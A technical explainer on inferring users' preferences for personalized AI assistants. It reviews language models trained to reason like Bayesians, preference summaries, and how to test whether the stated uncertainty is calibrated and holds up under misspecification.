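Van Steenkiste and Linzen (2026), two of the researchers, suggest in *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* that language models can internalize the core principles of Bayesian inference. A model might make good recommendations without having internalized these principles, so Tsvilodub and colleagues examined the internal activations of the three versions of Gemma.

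On conversations left out of training, the version trained with Bayesian teaching agreed with the exact assistant's recommendation 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the version trained on correct answers. Changing the order of the first four rounds made no significant difference to either version. Unlike a Deep Set, which ignores order by design, a language model has to learn to ignore it.

The researchers then trained linear probes to recover the exact assistant's probabilities for the user's preferences. These probes are simple formulas that predict a quantity from a model's activations. In both fine-tuned versions, they began to work between layers 15 and 25 of 42. The average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the exact probabilities fell to 0.25 after Bayesian teaching and 0.40 after training on correct answers. A uniform guess would score between 0.62 and 0.77, depending on the feature,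 and probes of the version without fine-tuning did about as badly.

Activations can contain information that has no effect on the output. To check whether the model uses the preference information, the researchers blended the pattern typical of users with a particular preference, such as a liking for low prices, into its activations. If the model uses this information, its recommendation should change in the same cases as the exact assistant's, and to the same flight. The version trained with Bayesian teaching matched the exact assistant in 77% of cases, with equal weight given to cases where the recommendation should change and cases where it should not. The version trained on correct answers scored 52%, which Tsvilodub and colleagues consider close to chance.

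Calculating the best flight exactly from the preferences that the probes recovered raised agreement with the exact assistant from 84% to 86% after Bayesian teaching, and from 69% to 78% after training on correct answers. The model trained on correct answers therefore contains information about the user that it doesn't fully use. After Bayesian teaching, most of the remaining error seems to come from the inferred preferences.

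How the model combines the rounds is less clear. When the researchers blocked some connections so that information could flow only from each round to the next, agreement fell from 84% to 56%. When they allowed only a route that gathers evidence from all the rounds at once, agreement fell to 68%. The model's method may therefore be closer to pooling all of a user's choices than to applying Bayes' rule to one choice at a time.

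The model's choices are also more decisive than the exact assistant's. It gives its preferred flight an average probability of 0.74, compared with 0.46 for the exact assistant, and Tsvilodub and colleagues suggest that the model may be less sensitive to fine differences in uncertainty. But the exact assistant has an 81% chance of being right. The 0.46 is a separate figure, calculated by applying a many-option version of the logistic rule to the expected rewards, so it depends on the scale of those rewards. Multiplying them by four brings the exact assistant's probabilities much closer to the model's.

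A better comparison is with the model's accuracy, which Qiu and colleagues measured at 76% after Bayesian teaching, close to the average probability of 0.74. The version trained on correct answers gives its preferred flight a probability of 0.72 but was right only 61% of the time in their test, so it seems overconfident. These comparisons are rough because the probabilities and accuracies come from slightly different tests.

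### Tests of other models

All the untrained models above date from 2025 or earlier, and their failures may not carry over to current frontier models. In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on seven open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, but these also came from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families. They gave each model 50 film ratings by one of four types of user. Larger models identified the type more accurately, but this didn't reliably lead to good predictions of how the user would rate another film. Similarly, Gemma recommended the wrong flights even when it received the user's preferences. In a simpler test with biased coins, small models often revised their estimates too little, and large ones often moved theirs too far towards 0 or 1.

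Another approach uses the language model only for the prior and updates that prior with an explicit calculation. In *Agentic-Priors*, Arcanjo, Li and Stein (2026) tested this on seven sets of real survey choices and travel records, covering transport, cars, beer and credit cards. The language model estimates once how a new person would probably trade things off, such as how much they would pay to save an hour of travel. A program converts the estimate into a prior for a logit model like the one in the mixed logit, then applies Bayes' rule after each choice. Prompting the language model with the past choices to predict the next one was never significantly better than this method, and was up to 18 points less accurate.

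For people with no recorded choices, predictions from the stated prior were 5 to 40 points more accurate than those from an uninformed prior. But measured by log-loss, which scores the predicted probabilities, the stated prior did only as well as a survey of about 6 to 40 people. A service with millions of users would soon have enough records of its own to estimate a better prior.

### Preferences written as a summary

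A language model can also represent a user's inferred preferences as text instead of a user vector. In *POPI* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), one model turns a user's comparisons, comments or profile into a short summary, and a second model answers the user's prompts with the summary in its context. All users share both models, so this too is amortized inference.

To train the first model, the program samples several summaries for the same user and gives each one a reward of

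log [1 / (1 + e^(−βM))]

Here β is a constant, and M measures how much the summary shifts the second model towards the answer that the user chose. M is the rise in the chosen answer's log probability, compared with a reference model that has no summary, minus the same rise for the rejected answer. With β = 0.1, a summary with M = 0 gets a reward of −0.69, and one with M = 10 gets −0.31. Reinforcement learning then makes summaries with higher rewards more likely. A penalty for departing from the original model's writing keeps the summaries readable and, as a side effect, makes them shorter.

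One of the test datasets contains explanations for readers at five levels of education. A user's four comparisons took up 3,175 tokens (pieces of words) in raw form and 53 as a summary. The second model, left unchanged, predicted 71% of choices from the summaries, and 56% from either the raw comparisons or an untrained model's summaries. Training the second model as well raised accuracy from 71% to 80%. Three methods that learn a vector for each user scored 61% to 65%, but those vectors had no measure of uncertainty, so the result doesn't show how a summary compares with a full posterior. In open-ended role-play, the unchanged second model predicted only 55% of choices from the summaries.

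A vector works only with the model trained to use it, whereas any language model can process a summary. Chen and colleagues gave the summaries to eight other models. GPT-4o then compared their answers with unpersonalized ones, judging by a written persona that defined each user. For the explanations, answers based on summaries won 71% of the time, and those based on raw comparisons won 63%. But for DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 4 Sonnet, raw comparisons worked better than summaries, which suggests that strong models can use details that a summary leaves out. In role-play, the summaries made Claude 4 Sonnet's answers worse than its unpersonalized ones, with a win rate of 38%.

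### What the million in AlignX refers to

Chen and colleagues had much weaker results on AlignX, a dataset that Li, Guan and colleagues built largely from Reddit (*From 1,000,000 Users to Every User*, 2026). With an unchanged second model, POPI correctly predicted 50% of choices from a user's comparisons and 51% from comments, no better than chance.

AlignX consists of 1,311,622 training examples, not records of a million people as the paper's title suggests. For each of the 1,225,988 examples that come from Reddit, a program assembles a separate artificial user. It starts from a post with several replies, which a language model rates on 90 dimensions such as the need for autonomy or an interest in cars. The program groups the replies by their ratings, picks two from different groups and randomly labels one as preferred. It then searches the rest of the data for 16 comments with ratings similar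 to those of the preferred reply, and for 16 similar pairs of replies. These become the user's history, although the comments may come from 16 different authors, none of whom compared the two replies.

Li and colleagues had a language model write each user's description by comparing the preferred reply with the rejected one. They did this for the test examples too, so the description reflects the replies that the model has to choose between. This probably explains why their best model predicted 91% of choices from descriptions but only 60% from comments and 58% from comparisons. The two lower figures are better estimates of how much the model can infer from behaviour, but even they come from histories selected to be consistent.

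A second version of their model first converts the user's information into a list of likes and dislikes on the 90 dimensions, then answers from a written form of that list. It predicted 71% of choices from mixed information, and 91% when it received the correct list. Only 36% of the inferred likes and 42% of the inferred dislikes were correct, mostly because the model listed weak preferences where there were none. Inference from eight examples took 16 seconds, so a million users would take 188 days on one machine.

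Li and colleagues also tested large general-purpose models on 868 comparisons by real participants in PRISM. GPT-4 predicted 83% of choices and DeepSeek-R1 84% when the prompt included the participant's other comparisons. Variational Reward Factorization, the method with shared base reward functions, predicted 62% on a different selection of PRISM pairs. But Li and colleagues inspected the pairs by hand and found that most reflect qualities that nearly everyone wants, such as friendliness, so a model could score well by recognizing the better answer without inferring anything about the participant.

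### A readable summary or a user vector

Users can read and correct a summary, which they can't do with a vector. But a summary usually contains no probabilities. "Prefers detailed answers" would describe both a user who picked detail three times out of four and one who picked it thirty times out of forty, although the longer record is much stronger evidence. An assistant with only that sentence can't work out which user it should ask another question, or how much one contrary choice should change its estimate. A program could calculate both from the means and variances that Variational Reward Factorization stores, although these are less reliable for users whose choices conflict.

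A language model could add probabilities to its summary, but someone would have to check them against real choices. When Arcanjo and colleagues asked for a plausible range around each stated trade-off, they had to widen the ranges about 16-fold to make them useful. Asking the same question repeatedly was no better, because the variation in the answers came from the randomness of text generation, not from uncertainty about the person. Training can improve the probabilities a model gives. Qiu and colleagues asked Gemma to rate a user's preferences and calculated recommendations from the probabilities it gave to each rating. These recommendations were 48% accurate before Bayesian teaching and 72% after.

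A system can also combine the two forms. *From Weights to Words* (2026) keeps a numerical preference vector, fitted with a version of the Bradley–Terry model, and translates it into sentences. After each choice, the user sees a few provisional statements about what they like and can confirm or edit them. The program then uses the corrections along with the choices. The wording ranges from "prefer to skip" to "love", so it conveys how strong an inferred preference is but not how certain the inference is.

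## Whether the stated uncertainty is right, on average and for each person

An assistant can rely on its probabilities about users only if they match how often its predictions are true. In the four-choice example, a network is calibrated if it gives a taste of 2 its true share of 56%, and overconfident if it gives it 98%. When a taste can take any value, researchers usually check coverage, the share of cases in which a stated interval contains the true value. A calibrated network's 90% intervals contain the true value for 90% of people.

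The result for a single user can't show whether a network is calibrated. In the earlier example of shrinkage, the 95% interval for a user with a taste of 3 missed the true value, even though the calculation was exact. Checking calibration requires many users whose true tastes are known, and only a simulator can supply them.

### Simulation-based calibration

The standard test comes from Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018), in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*. For a single taste, it works like this:

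1. Draw a true taste from the prior.
2. Simulate the choices of a person with that taste.
3. Run the inference on those choices and draw, say, 99 tastes from the resulting posterior.
4. Count how many of the 99 are lower than the true taste. This count is the rank of the true taste.
5. Repeat for many simulated people and plot a histogram of the ranks.

If the inference is exact, all ranks from 0 to 99 are equally likely because, given the person's choices, the true taste is a random draw from the same posterior as the other 99.

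The shape of the histogram shows what is wrong. If a network outputs bell curves half as wide as they should be, its 90% intervals contain the true taste only 59% of the time, and the ranks pile up at both ends because the true taste often lies above or below nearly all the draws. Curves that are too wide produce a hump in the middle, and estimates that are too low produce too many high ranks. The histogram can also reveal errors that coverage misses. In a test on 2,000 simulated Ebola epidemics, *Generative Modeling* (2025) found coverage close to the stated level but significantly uneven ranks for at least three parameters.

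According to Kühmichel and colleagues, the test usually takes hundreds of simulated datasets, each with its own posterior. Amortization makes computing these posteriors fast. Hough and Bloom tested their network on 4,999 simulated pairs of stars and found roughly even ranks for all sixteen properties. At the speeds they report, MCMC would have taken almost 26 years on an 80-core machine, while the network takes about two seconds. The test also checks the same network that will serve users, whereas testing a method that fits each person separately shows only how well it worked for other people.

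A network can pass a calibration check without learning anything from users' choices. If the three tastes in the four-choice example are equally common, a network that assigns each taste a probability of one third for every user is perfectly calibrated. Posterior collapse could produce such a network. Developers therefore need to measure how much the network learns from the choices. One measure is the expected information gain, the average rise in the log probability of the true taste from prior to posterior. For users who picked detail three times out of four, the true posterior gains 1.10 − 0.73 = 0.37. *Amortized Inference for Sampling Distributions Where the Bootstrap Fails* (2026) also recommends checking whether predicted interval widths rise and fall with the true ones, and how the network responds to pure noise.

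### Overconfidence from too few simulations

Networks often fail these tests. *A Trust Crisis In Simulation-Based Inference?* (Hermans, Delaunoy and colleagues, 2021) measured coverage on seven simulators, including models of epidemics, queues and colliding black holes, with between 1,024 and 131,072 training simulations. Every method tested was overconfident on at least one problem. Overconfidence tended to be worse with few simulations, but large numbers did not guarantee good coverage. Amortized methods did better than methods that estimate one posterior at a time. Averaging the posteriors of five separately trained networks consistently raised coverage, though not always enough.

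The proof that training leads to the true posterior assumes an unlimited supply of simulated people. With a fixed set, as Regier (2026) explains in *Cross-Fitting for Neural Posterior Estimation*, the loss favours networks that put extremely high probability on the training examples. If a network's typical error is 0.4 on the people it trained on and 0.8 on new people, training will set the predicted spread near 0.4, half what it should be for new people. To correct this, Regier predicts each simulated person's taste with a network trained on the others and then fits the spread to those errors, which typically improved calibration.

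Laplante, Hikida and colleagues (2026), in *Conservative neural posterior estimation via distributionally robust training*, found that standard training was still overconfident on two of four benchmark problems, even with larger numbers of simulations. They had turned off early stopping, a common safeguard, so developers who use it might do better. Overconfidence was severe on a cosmology problem with 900 training simulations. Their own method came closest to the stated coverage on that problem. It penalizes a network if small changes to the simulated data or parameters would change its loss sharply.

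*Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (Delaunoy, 2024) describes another remedy, balancing, which usually made networks either nearly calibrated or too cautious. But the balanced network in Laplante and colleagues' cosmology test was still strongly overconfident. With 30,000 simulations per task, the coverage of *OneFlowSBI* (2026) was close to the stated level on most tasks but clearly too low on one, where the network also had to model 92 columns of noise.

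Overfitting should be less of a problem when the simulator is a simple model of choice, because it runs fast enough to generate new simulated people throughout training. It could become a problem again if the simulator were a slow language model acting as a user, or if the network trained on real people. For example, Variational Reward Factorization (VRF), which describes users as mixtures of shared reward functions, learned from only about 620 participants in PRISM.

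Developers can also correct the stated levels after training. The 99.9% intervals of the network with half-width curves contain the true taste 90% of the time, so a developer could relabel them as 90% intervals, but this would apply the same correction to everyone.

### Good average coverage, poor coverage for a group

Suppose a network's 90% intervals contain the true taste for 92.6% of typical users but for only 40% of an unusual 5%. Overall coverage is 0.95 × 92.6% + 0.05 × 40%, or about 90%, so a check of average coverage would not reveal the problem. Among a million users, the intervals would miss the true tastes of 30,000 of the 50,000 unusual users.

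Because of shrinkage, even exact inference can leave a gap nearly this large. In the earlier example with five observations per person, among the 5% of users with the most extreme tastes, 90% intervals contain the true taste only 55% of the time, compared with 92% for everyone else. For a user with a taste of 3, the interval has a 32% chance of containing it.

Among users with the same observations, 90% of an exact posterior's 90% intervals contain the true taste. The posterior is therefore calibrated for every group that the system can identify from the data it uses, but not for people who share a hidden taste. To estimate those people's tastes better, the system needs to observe more of their choices or use a prior that includes something else known about them, such as their profession.

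An inference network can also be miscalibrated for particular kinds of record, and local tests can detect this. The test in *Diagnostics for Conditional Density Models and Bayesian Inference Algorithms* (2021) checks whether each simulated person's true value falls below a given quantile of the posterior, then trains a second model to predict the result from the person's data. If the second model predicts that the true value falls below the 5% quantile for 20% of people with a certain kind of record, the intervals for those people are wrong.

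Testing whether the stated uncertainty is right for each person (a local test) takes more simulations than testing whether it is right on average (a global test). *Machine Learning Techniques for Astrophysics and Cosmology* (2026) warns that local tests may be impossible in realistic cases, but a fast simulator of choices could supply enough data. The test results would hold only for people who behave like the simulated ones.

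### User vectors have no true value

A user's taste for tables has a true value, at least in a simulation, but the user vectors in VRF and Variational Preference Learning have none because their entries get their meaning from the reward model trained alongside them. Retraining from a different random start could give the same user quite different numbers.

A developer could draw a vector from the prior, use the reward model to simulate choices, and rank the vector among draws from the posterior inferred from those choices. This would test whether the inference network correctly inverts the reward model. But real users have no true vector to compare with, so developers can check only the choices predicted for them.

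Lee and colleagues checked VRF's stated probabilities using the expected calibration error. They sorted predictions into ten bins by stated probability. Each bin's error is the gap between the average stated probability and how often the predicted outcome occurred. The final figure is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin. The table also includes log-loss, for which lower is better.

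| Data | Calibration error, shared model | Calibration error, VRF | Log-loss, shared model | Log-loss, VRF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM (synthetic, most diverse setting) | 0.016 | 0.010 | 0.258 | 0.175 |
| PRISM (real people) | 0.084 | 0.027 | 0.686 | 0.635 |
| Reddit summaries, 100 training comparisons per person | 0.135 | 0.076 | 0.757 | 0.686 |
| Reddit summaries, 150 training comparisons per person | 0.116 | 0.122 | 0.728 | 0.720 |

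On PRISM, the average gap fell from 8.4 percentage points to 2.7. In the last row VRF did slightly worse, but the shared model's error varied by about 0.036 between training runs, so the difference is probably due to chance. A more serious problem is that both models did worse there than always predicting 50%, which would give a log-loss of 0.693.

A model can have a low calibration error without making informative predictions. The shared model predicts 60% of PRISM choices correctly. If it had always given its favoured answer a probability of 60%, its calibration error would have been close to zero and its log-loss 0.673, better than its actual 0.686. VRF's log-loss of 0.635 is lower than it could achieve by giving its favoured answer the same probability every time, so its probabilities separate easier predictions from harder ones.

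These figures pool predictions from all users, so opposite errors can cancel. Suppose a model makes the same number of predictions for two users, gives each prediction a probability of 70%, and is right 90% of the time for one user and 50% for the other. The pooled calibration error is zero, although the probabilities are wrong for both users. Lee and colleagues sorted PRISM users who were absent from training into three groups by VRF's uncertainty about them, and VRF was the most accurate method in each group, but they report calibration only for all users together.

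The way developers collect choices may also harm calibration. In *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) point out that Bradley–Terry training treats a 51% preference and a 99% preference as the same vote. They recommend recording how confident people are and training with a score that uses that confidence. With unlimited votes on each pair, the Bradley–Terry loss would recover the right probabilities, because an option preferred at 51% would lose almost half the votes. But personalized reward models rarely have more than one vote per user on a pair.

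### Whether uncertainty tracks success

*The Missing Coefficients* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduced Bayesian Pairwise Merging, which infers how much weight a user puts on each of several named qualities, such as imagery in stories. Developers can therefore simulate users with known weights and compare the inferred weights with them. The method starts from copies of a language model, each fine-tuned to do well on one quality. It uses 29 copies for summarizing radiology reports, 21 for captioning images and 16 for writing stories. It infers the user's weights with a Bradley–Terry likelihood and blends the copies in those proportions. It runs MCMC for each user, so it isn't amortized, but developers can check its posterior in the same ways as an amortized one.

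Language models simulated six or seven users per task. With 100 choices from each user, the personalized blend beat an equal blend in 92% of decided comparisons for radiology, 77% for captions and 64% for stories. Uncertainty was the average spread of the posterior divided by that of the prior. Users with lower uncertainty tended to have higher win rates, but the association was weak for stories.

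This is weak evidence that the uncertainty is right. With six users, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The association could also arise because a user who values all the qualities about equally gains little over an equal blend, however certain the estimate is. Accounting for uncertainty also did not always produce better results. Blends based on the single best-fitting weights, with no prior, beat those based on the posterior mean in 72%, 55% and 57% of decided comparisons on the three tasks.

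Shen, Wu and colleagues also measured coverage of the weights on simulated choices. When the simulated weights came from the assumed prior, 90% intervals contained the true values 88.9% of the time after ten choices and 89.2% after 25. But intervals from the prior alone did just as well and were slightly narrower, so the choices had not narrowed them on average. Randomly reversing 15% of the choices hardly affected coverage. Assuming a prior twice as concentrated as the true one lowered coverage to between 71% and 77%.

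Averaging over qualities can hide errors, just as averaging over users can. In one test, the simulated user put a weight of 0.8 on a single quality and divided the rest equally among the others. Coverage was between 93.6% and 96.6%, apparently better than required. But if the intervals always missed the large weight and always contained the small ones, coverage on the three tasks would be 15/16, 20/21 and 28/29, or 93.8%, 95.2% and 96.6%. The close match suggests that the intervals nearly always missed the weight of the quality this user cared about most. Shen, Wu and colleagues warn that average coverage can hide intervals that miss large weights.

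### How many choices a test would need

To test calibration for one person, a developer has to set aside some of that person's choices, predict them from the others, and compare the stated probabilities with the results. Suppose every prediction has a stated probability of 75%. With nine held-out choices, about the number available per person in PRISM, anything from four to nine correct predictions is consistent with 75%. Measuring the true accuracy to within 10 points, with 95% confidence, takes about 72 choices, and getting within 5 points takes about 290.

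Few users will make that many comparisons, so most tests will have to group people. Predictions for the same person tend to be right or wrong together, so several choices from one person provide less information than the same number from different people. If this correlation is 0.1, nine choices from one person are worth about five from different people. Measuring a group's rate to within 5 points would then take 58 people with nine choices each. If the group is 5% of the population, a random sample would need about 1,160 people. The PRISM participants whom Lee and colleagues left out of training would include about 31 members of such a group, enough to measure the group's rate to within about 7 points.

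A company with a million users could do much better, since one held-out choice from each of 50,000 unusual users would measure their rate to within 0.4 points. Finding those users is difficult because developers have to define the group without looking at the held-out choices. Otherwise, a group made up of badly predicted users would include many who were badly predicted only by chance. Developers could define the group using the reference choices, a survey, or known facts such as a user's language. They could also adapt the local test by training a second model to predict, from a user's reference choices, how often the system will be right about that user. The held-out comparisons should be chosen at random, because an assistant that mostly shows answers it predicts a user will like collects little data about its mistakes.

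Testing whether an interval contains a real person's taste is harder because it requires a precise, independent estimate of that taste, which a paid panel could provide. If a panelist sees 100 pairs of answers that differ only in detail and picks the more detailed one 75 times, their taste for detail is about 1.1, give or take 0.45. A developer could also infer that taste from ten of the panelist's other choices and check how often the two estimates agree across the panel, allowing for the error in both. This would work only for named tastes that stayed the same over all 110 questions.

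## People unlike those the network was trained on

A network that passes every calibration test on simulated people can still fail on real ones. Its model of how people choose may be wrong, and then even an exact calculation gives a wrong answer. Or a person's data may be so unlike the training data that the network's output no longer matches what the model implies. Most fixes address only one of these problems.

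A model is misspecified if none of its settings could have produced the distribution of the real data. A simulation gap is any difference between the simulated training data and the data the network receives in use. Misspecification causes a simulation gap, but so does a population whose tastes are distributed differently from the prior, even if the rule for how people choose is right.

### Slips

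Suppose a user compares a detailed answer with a brief one 20 times and picks the detailed one 14 times. As before, the user's taste for detail is 2, 0 or −2, with equal prior probability. But people sometimes click without reading. If a user with a taste of 2 chooses at random a fifth of the time, they pick the detailed answer with probability 0.8 × 0.881 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.805, instead of 0.881.

| Taste for detail | Chance of a detailed pick, no slips | Posterior, no slips | Chance of a detailed pick, 20% random | Posterior, 20% random |
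|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.34 | 0.805 | 0.74 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.66 | 0.5 | 0.26 |
| −2 | 0.119 | below 0.01 | 0.195 | below 0.01 |

A model that ignores slips assigns a 66% probability to the user being indifferent, because a user who likes detail and never makes a mistake would be unlikely to pick the brief option six times. A model that allows for slips assigns a 74% probability to the user preferring detail. Both calculations are exact, so a better network or a longer MCMC run would not correct an error caused by choosing the wrong model.

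The error would be fairly common. Among users who like detail but choose at random a fifth of the time, 18% would pick detail so rarely that the model without slips would give indifference a higher probability than a preference for detail. The model with slips would make the same error for 8% of these users.

The answer also depends on how often people slip and choose at random, which nobody knows in advance. For this record, indifference and a taste for detail are equally probable if about 6% of choices are random. A model that assumes no slips gives a taste for detail the higher probability once the user's share of detailed choices passes 72%. If the true slip rate is 20%, a user with that taste picks detail 80% of the time in the long run, so more data would eventually correct the model. But if more than 43% of choices were random, each further choice would tend to raise the probability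 the model gives to indifference.

### When a network departs from its own model

If an MCMC run converges, it gives the posterior of the assumed model, however badly that model describes reality. Kühmichel and colleagues point out that a network has no such guarantee. Given data unlike its training simulations, it can make an extrapolation error, in which its output reflects the training data and the network's design and doesn't correspond to a Bayesian update under any coherent model.

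Schmitt, Bürkner and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Model Misspecification in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Neural Networks*, measured extrapolation error with the diffusion model of decisions, which was also used in the study of 1.2 million people. They trained a network on clean simulated response times and tested it on 100 clean simulated datasets and 100 with each of three kinds of contamination. In the contaminated datasets, 10% of responses were fast guesses, very slow responses like those caused by mind-wandering, or a mix of both. They compared the network's posteriors with those from MCMC. The MCMC runs used the same model without contamination, so the comparison isolates extrapolation error from the error caused by using the wrong model.

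| Test data | Distance between network and MCMC posteriors | Distance between summaries of test and training data |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| 10% slow responses | 0.55 | 1.18 |
| 10% fast guesses | 2.66 | 2.68 |
| 10% fast and slow | 1.90 | 2.33 |

The distance in both columns is the maximum mean discrepancy, which is zero for identical distributions. The network and MCMC almost matched on clean data. Slow, distracted responses doubled the median distance between them, and fast guesses raised it tenfold.

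Fast guesses probably do more damage because nobody in the simulation can respond sooner than the model's non-decision time, the time needed to see the picture and press the key. Wu, Radev and Tuerlinckx (2024), in *Testing and Improving the Robustness of Amortized Bayesian Inference for Cognitive Models*, found that a single extreme response among 100 could severely distort a network's estimates. With several very fast responses in the data, the network estimated a negative non-decision time, which is impossible and lies outside the prior.

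Networks sometimes extrapolate well. Wu and colleagues also trained a network to estimate the mean of a bell curve, then added one observation up to 100 standard deviations from zero. The network's estimate moved exactly as far as the true posterior mean did. The posterior mean here is little more than an average, which a network can easily extend beyond its training range. The outlier still pulled the estimate away from the curve's actual mean, but only because the assumed model doesn't allow for outliers.

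A person can also be unfamiliar to the network without being extreme in any one respect. In *Robust Amortized Bayesian Inference with Self-Consistency Losses on Unlabeled Data*, Mishra, Habermann and colleagues (2025) trained a network to infer ten unknowns from 1,024 simulated examples, then gave it data averaging 2 in all ten dimensions. That is 1.4 standard deviations from the mean in each dimension, but only about 3% of simulated examples are as far from the mean across all ten together. The network's posterior shrank to almost zero width, although the exact posterior is as wide for these data as for any other. A user who is moderately unusual in ten tastes could receive a similarly overconfident estimate. A fast simulator of choices could supply far more training examples, and the network would then probably fail only for users further from the average.

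Schmitt and colleagues used handwritten digits to test a network on groups absent from its training data. They trained it to infer 20 features of writing style from an image, using only the digits 0 to 4. Its root-mean-square error was 0.11 on those digits and between 0.75 and 0.99 on the digits 5 to 9. A second version also received a label for the digit, but its errors on unseen digits were about as large, between 0.69 and 1.22. By analogy, labeling a user as a surgeon or a Welsh speaker would not help a network much if its training data included nobody like that.

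### Detecting unfamiliar data

The usual test for unfamiliar data uses the summary network, which compresses each record into a short list of numbers. The lists for simulated people form a cloud, and the test measures how far a real person's list is from its centre. Li, Vehtari and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Bayesian Workflow*, use the Mahalanobis distance:

D = √[(s − m)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − m)]

Here s is the person's list, m is the average of the simulated lists, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the simulated lists. With one number per person, D is the number of standard deviations from the average. With several numbers, D also takes their correlations into account. Suppose one number measures a liking for tables, another measures a liking for headings, and their correlation is 0.8. A user one standard deviation above average on both has a distance of 1.05. A user one standard deviation above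 average on tables and one below on headings has a distance of 3.2, because few simulated people have that combination of tastes.

The test flags anyone whose distance exceeds that of 95% of simulated people. It therefore flags about 5% of perfectly ordinary users by design.

Schmitt and colleagues instead compare a group of real summaries with the simulated ones. They add a loss term in training that shapes the simulated summaries into a standard bell curve, which makes departures easier to measure. Larger groups make the test more reliable. In a trial with three faulty versions of an epidemic simulator, the test detected the faults from a single simulated epidemic 63%, 79% and nearly 100% of the time. With five epidemics, it almost always detected all three. A company could therefore tell much more easily that a group of a thousand users differs from its simulation than that a single user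 does.

Slips are an example of a problem that can be detected only across many users. In the simulation without slips, 20% of users pick the same kind of answer at least 19 times out of 20. If a fifth of real choices are random, only 5% of users do. But no individual record would look strange. About 2% of simulated users pick detail 14 times out of 20, so a network would have been trained on thousands of such records. It would accurately output the posterior of its wrong model, and the test would not detect the problem.

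Even the group comparison can fail if the company estimates its users' tastes from the same choices. A user with a taste of 2 who chooses at random a fifth of the time picks the more detailed option 80.5% of the time, and so does a user with a taste of 1.42 who never chooses at random. If every comparison offers the same contrast in detail, the company can't tell these users apart from their choices and may conclude that its users have mild tastes. If the contrast doubled, the first user would pick the more detailed option 89% of the time and the second 94%, so the company could eventually distinguish them by using a mix of easy and hard comparisons.

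No distance test can detect behaviour that looks ordinary but has an unusual reason behind it. A teacher who picks simple explanations to show to pupils leaves the same record as someone who prefers simple explanations. Inferring that the teacher prefers them too leads to errors only when the teacher asks something for personal use.

A short summary can also hide a gap. Schmitt and colleagues estimated two unknown means from 100 observations. A summary of two numbers was enough for the estimate but couldn't reveal a change in the noise. A summary of four numbers could, but the network that used it made larger errors on the altered data. The extra numbers probably respond to features irrelevant to the means, so unfamiliar values in them can disturb the estimate. A developer may therefore have to choose between a network that can reveal a gap and one whose estimates are less affected by it.

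The distance also does not measure how large the error is. For the network without labels, the nines had the largest distance of the unseen digits, 5.7, but the smallest error.

### Putting the mismatch into the simulator

Wu and colleagues' remedy is to include bad data in training. They replaced 10% of the simulated responses with random guesses, drew the response times for those guesses from a separate distribution, and trained the network to infer the true parameters anyway. The best distribution they tried had many very fast responses and a long tail of slow ones. The original network broke down when 1% of responses were contaminated, while the retrained network broke down only at about 25%.

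The retrained network was 12% to 24% less accurate on clean data, depending on the parameter. Its efficiency, by the usual measure, fell by up to 43%, which is roughly the precision lost by discarding 43% of the responses. The loss was smaller in the simpler task of estimating a mean, where accuracy hardly changed and efficiency fell by at most 9%.

Training on contaminated data also protects best against the kind of contamination included in training. When the contaminated response times were spread evenly between 0 and 20 seconds, the network handled slow responses well but broke down earlier on fast guesses, because few of the training examples were fast.

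Wu and colleagues then tested both networks on real data from three people who judged whether images were bright or dark. They were told to be fast in about 4,000 trials and accurate in about 4,000 others. People told to be fast normally decide on less evidence. The original network missed this effect in the raw data, but the retrained one found it both in the raw data and after the researchers removed extreme response times.

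For preferences, the equivalent is to make some simulated choices random. A network trained with 20% random choices would give the user in the slips example a 74% probability of liking detail. It would be a little less certain about users who never slip, giving one who picked the detailed answer four times out of four a probability of 87% instead of 91%. Wu and colleagues suggest estimating the share of contaminated data separately for each dataset, which for an assistant would mean estimating a slip rate for each user. They expect this to be difficult when the share is small, and a handful of choices would provide very little evidence about a user's slip rate.

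A simulator can include differences between populations too. Huang, Lee and He (2026), in *Amortized Data Borrowing with Exchangeability-Aware Neural Posterior Estimation*, examined how much a small clinical study should rely on data from an older one. They trained a network on simulated pairs of studies. In some pairs the studies were alike, while in others the patients differed or similar patients had different risks. When the risks differed strongly, the network's bias was up to five times smaller than that of the best standard method. A company might use the same design to decide how much to rely on data from last year's users to learn about this year's. But Huang and colleagues note that the approximation is valid only for mismatches within the range the simulator covers.

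### Making the network agree with Bayes' rule

Self-consistency training uses real people's data even though nobody knows their true parameters. For any taste θ, Bayes' rule implies that

likelihood of the choices given θ × prior of θ / posterior of θ = total probability of the choices

The right-hand side doesn't depend on θ, so an exact posterior gives the same ratio for every taste. The table applies this to the four-choice example, in which the user picked the detailed answer three times.

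| Taste for detail | Prior × likelihood | Ratio with the true posterior (0.56, 0.43, 0.01) | Ratio with an overconfident answer (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0272 | 0.0485 | 0.028 |
| 0 | 0.0208 | 0.0485 | 2.08 |
| −2 | 0.0005 | 0.0485 | 0.050 |

The unequal ratios in the last column show that the overconfident answer is wrong, and calculating them doesn't require knowing the user's true taste. Mishra and colleagues add the variance of the logarithm of this ratio to the training loss and calculate this term on real data. They prove that the term is lowest at the exact posterior, so it doesn't conflict with ordinary training on simulations.

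In their test with ten unknowns, the extra term made the posteriors nearly exact, even for data further out than any in training. As few as four real observations clearly improved the results. They also applied the method to air traffic from 15 European countries to the United States. An ordinary network was highly inaccurate for many of the countries. When the method was trained with data from eight of them, its estimates agreed closely with MCMC for all but one of the 15. On 1,000 unfamiliar simulated recordings of a neuron, the method reduced the error in nearly every case.

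The ratio requires a likelihood, which is easy to compute for Bradley–Terry choices. If a second network has to estimate it, the gains are smaller, and the extra term alone can't correct the two networks because they can satisfy Bayes' rule perfectly while ignoring the data. This happens if the posterior network always outputs the prior and the likelihood network gives every taste the same likelihood. The method also needs a density estimator that computes probabilities quickly, which favours normalizing flows over diffusion models.

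Self-consistency removes extrapolation error but does not change the model. If the model's formula ignores slips, training teaches the network to assign indifference a 66% probability for the user with 14 detailed picks, even when the training data includes thousands of real users' records.

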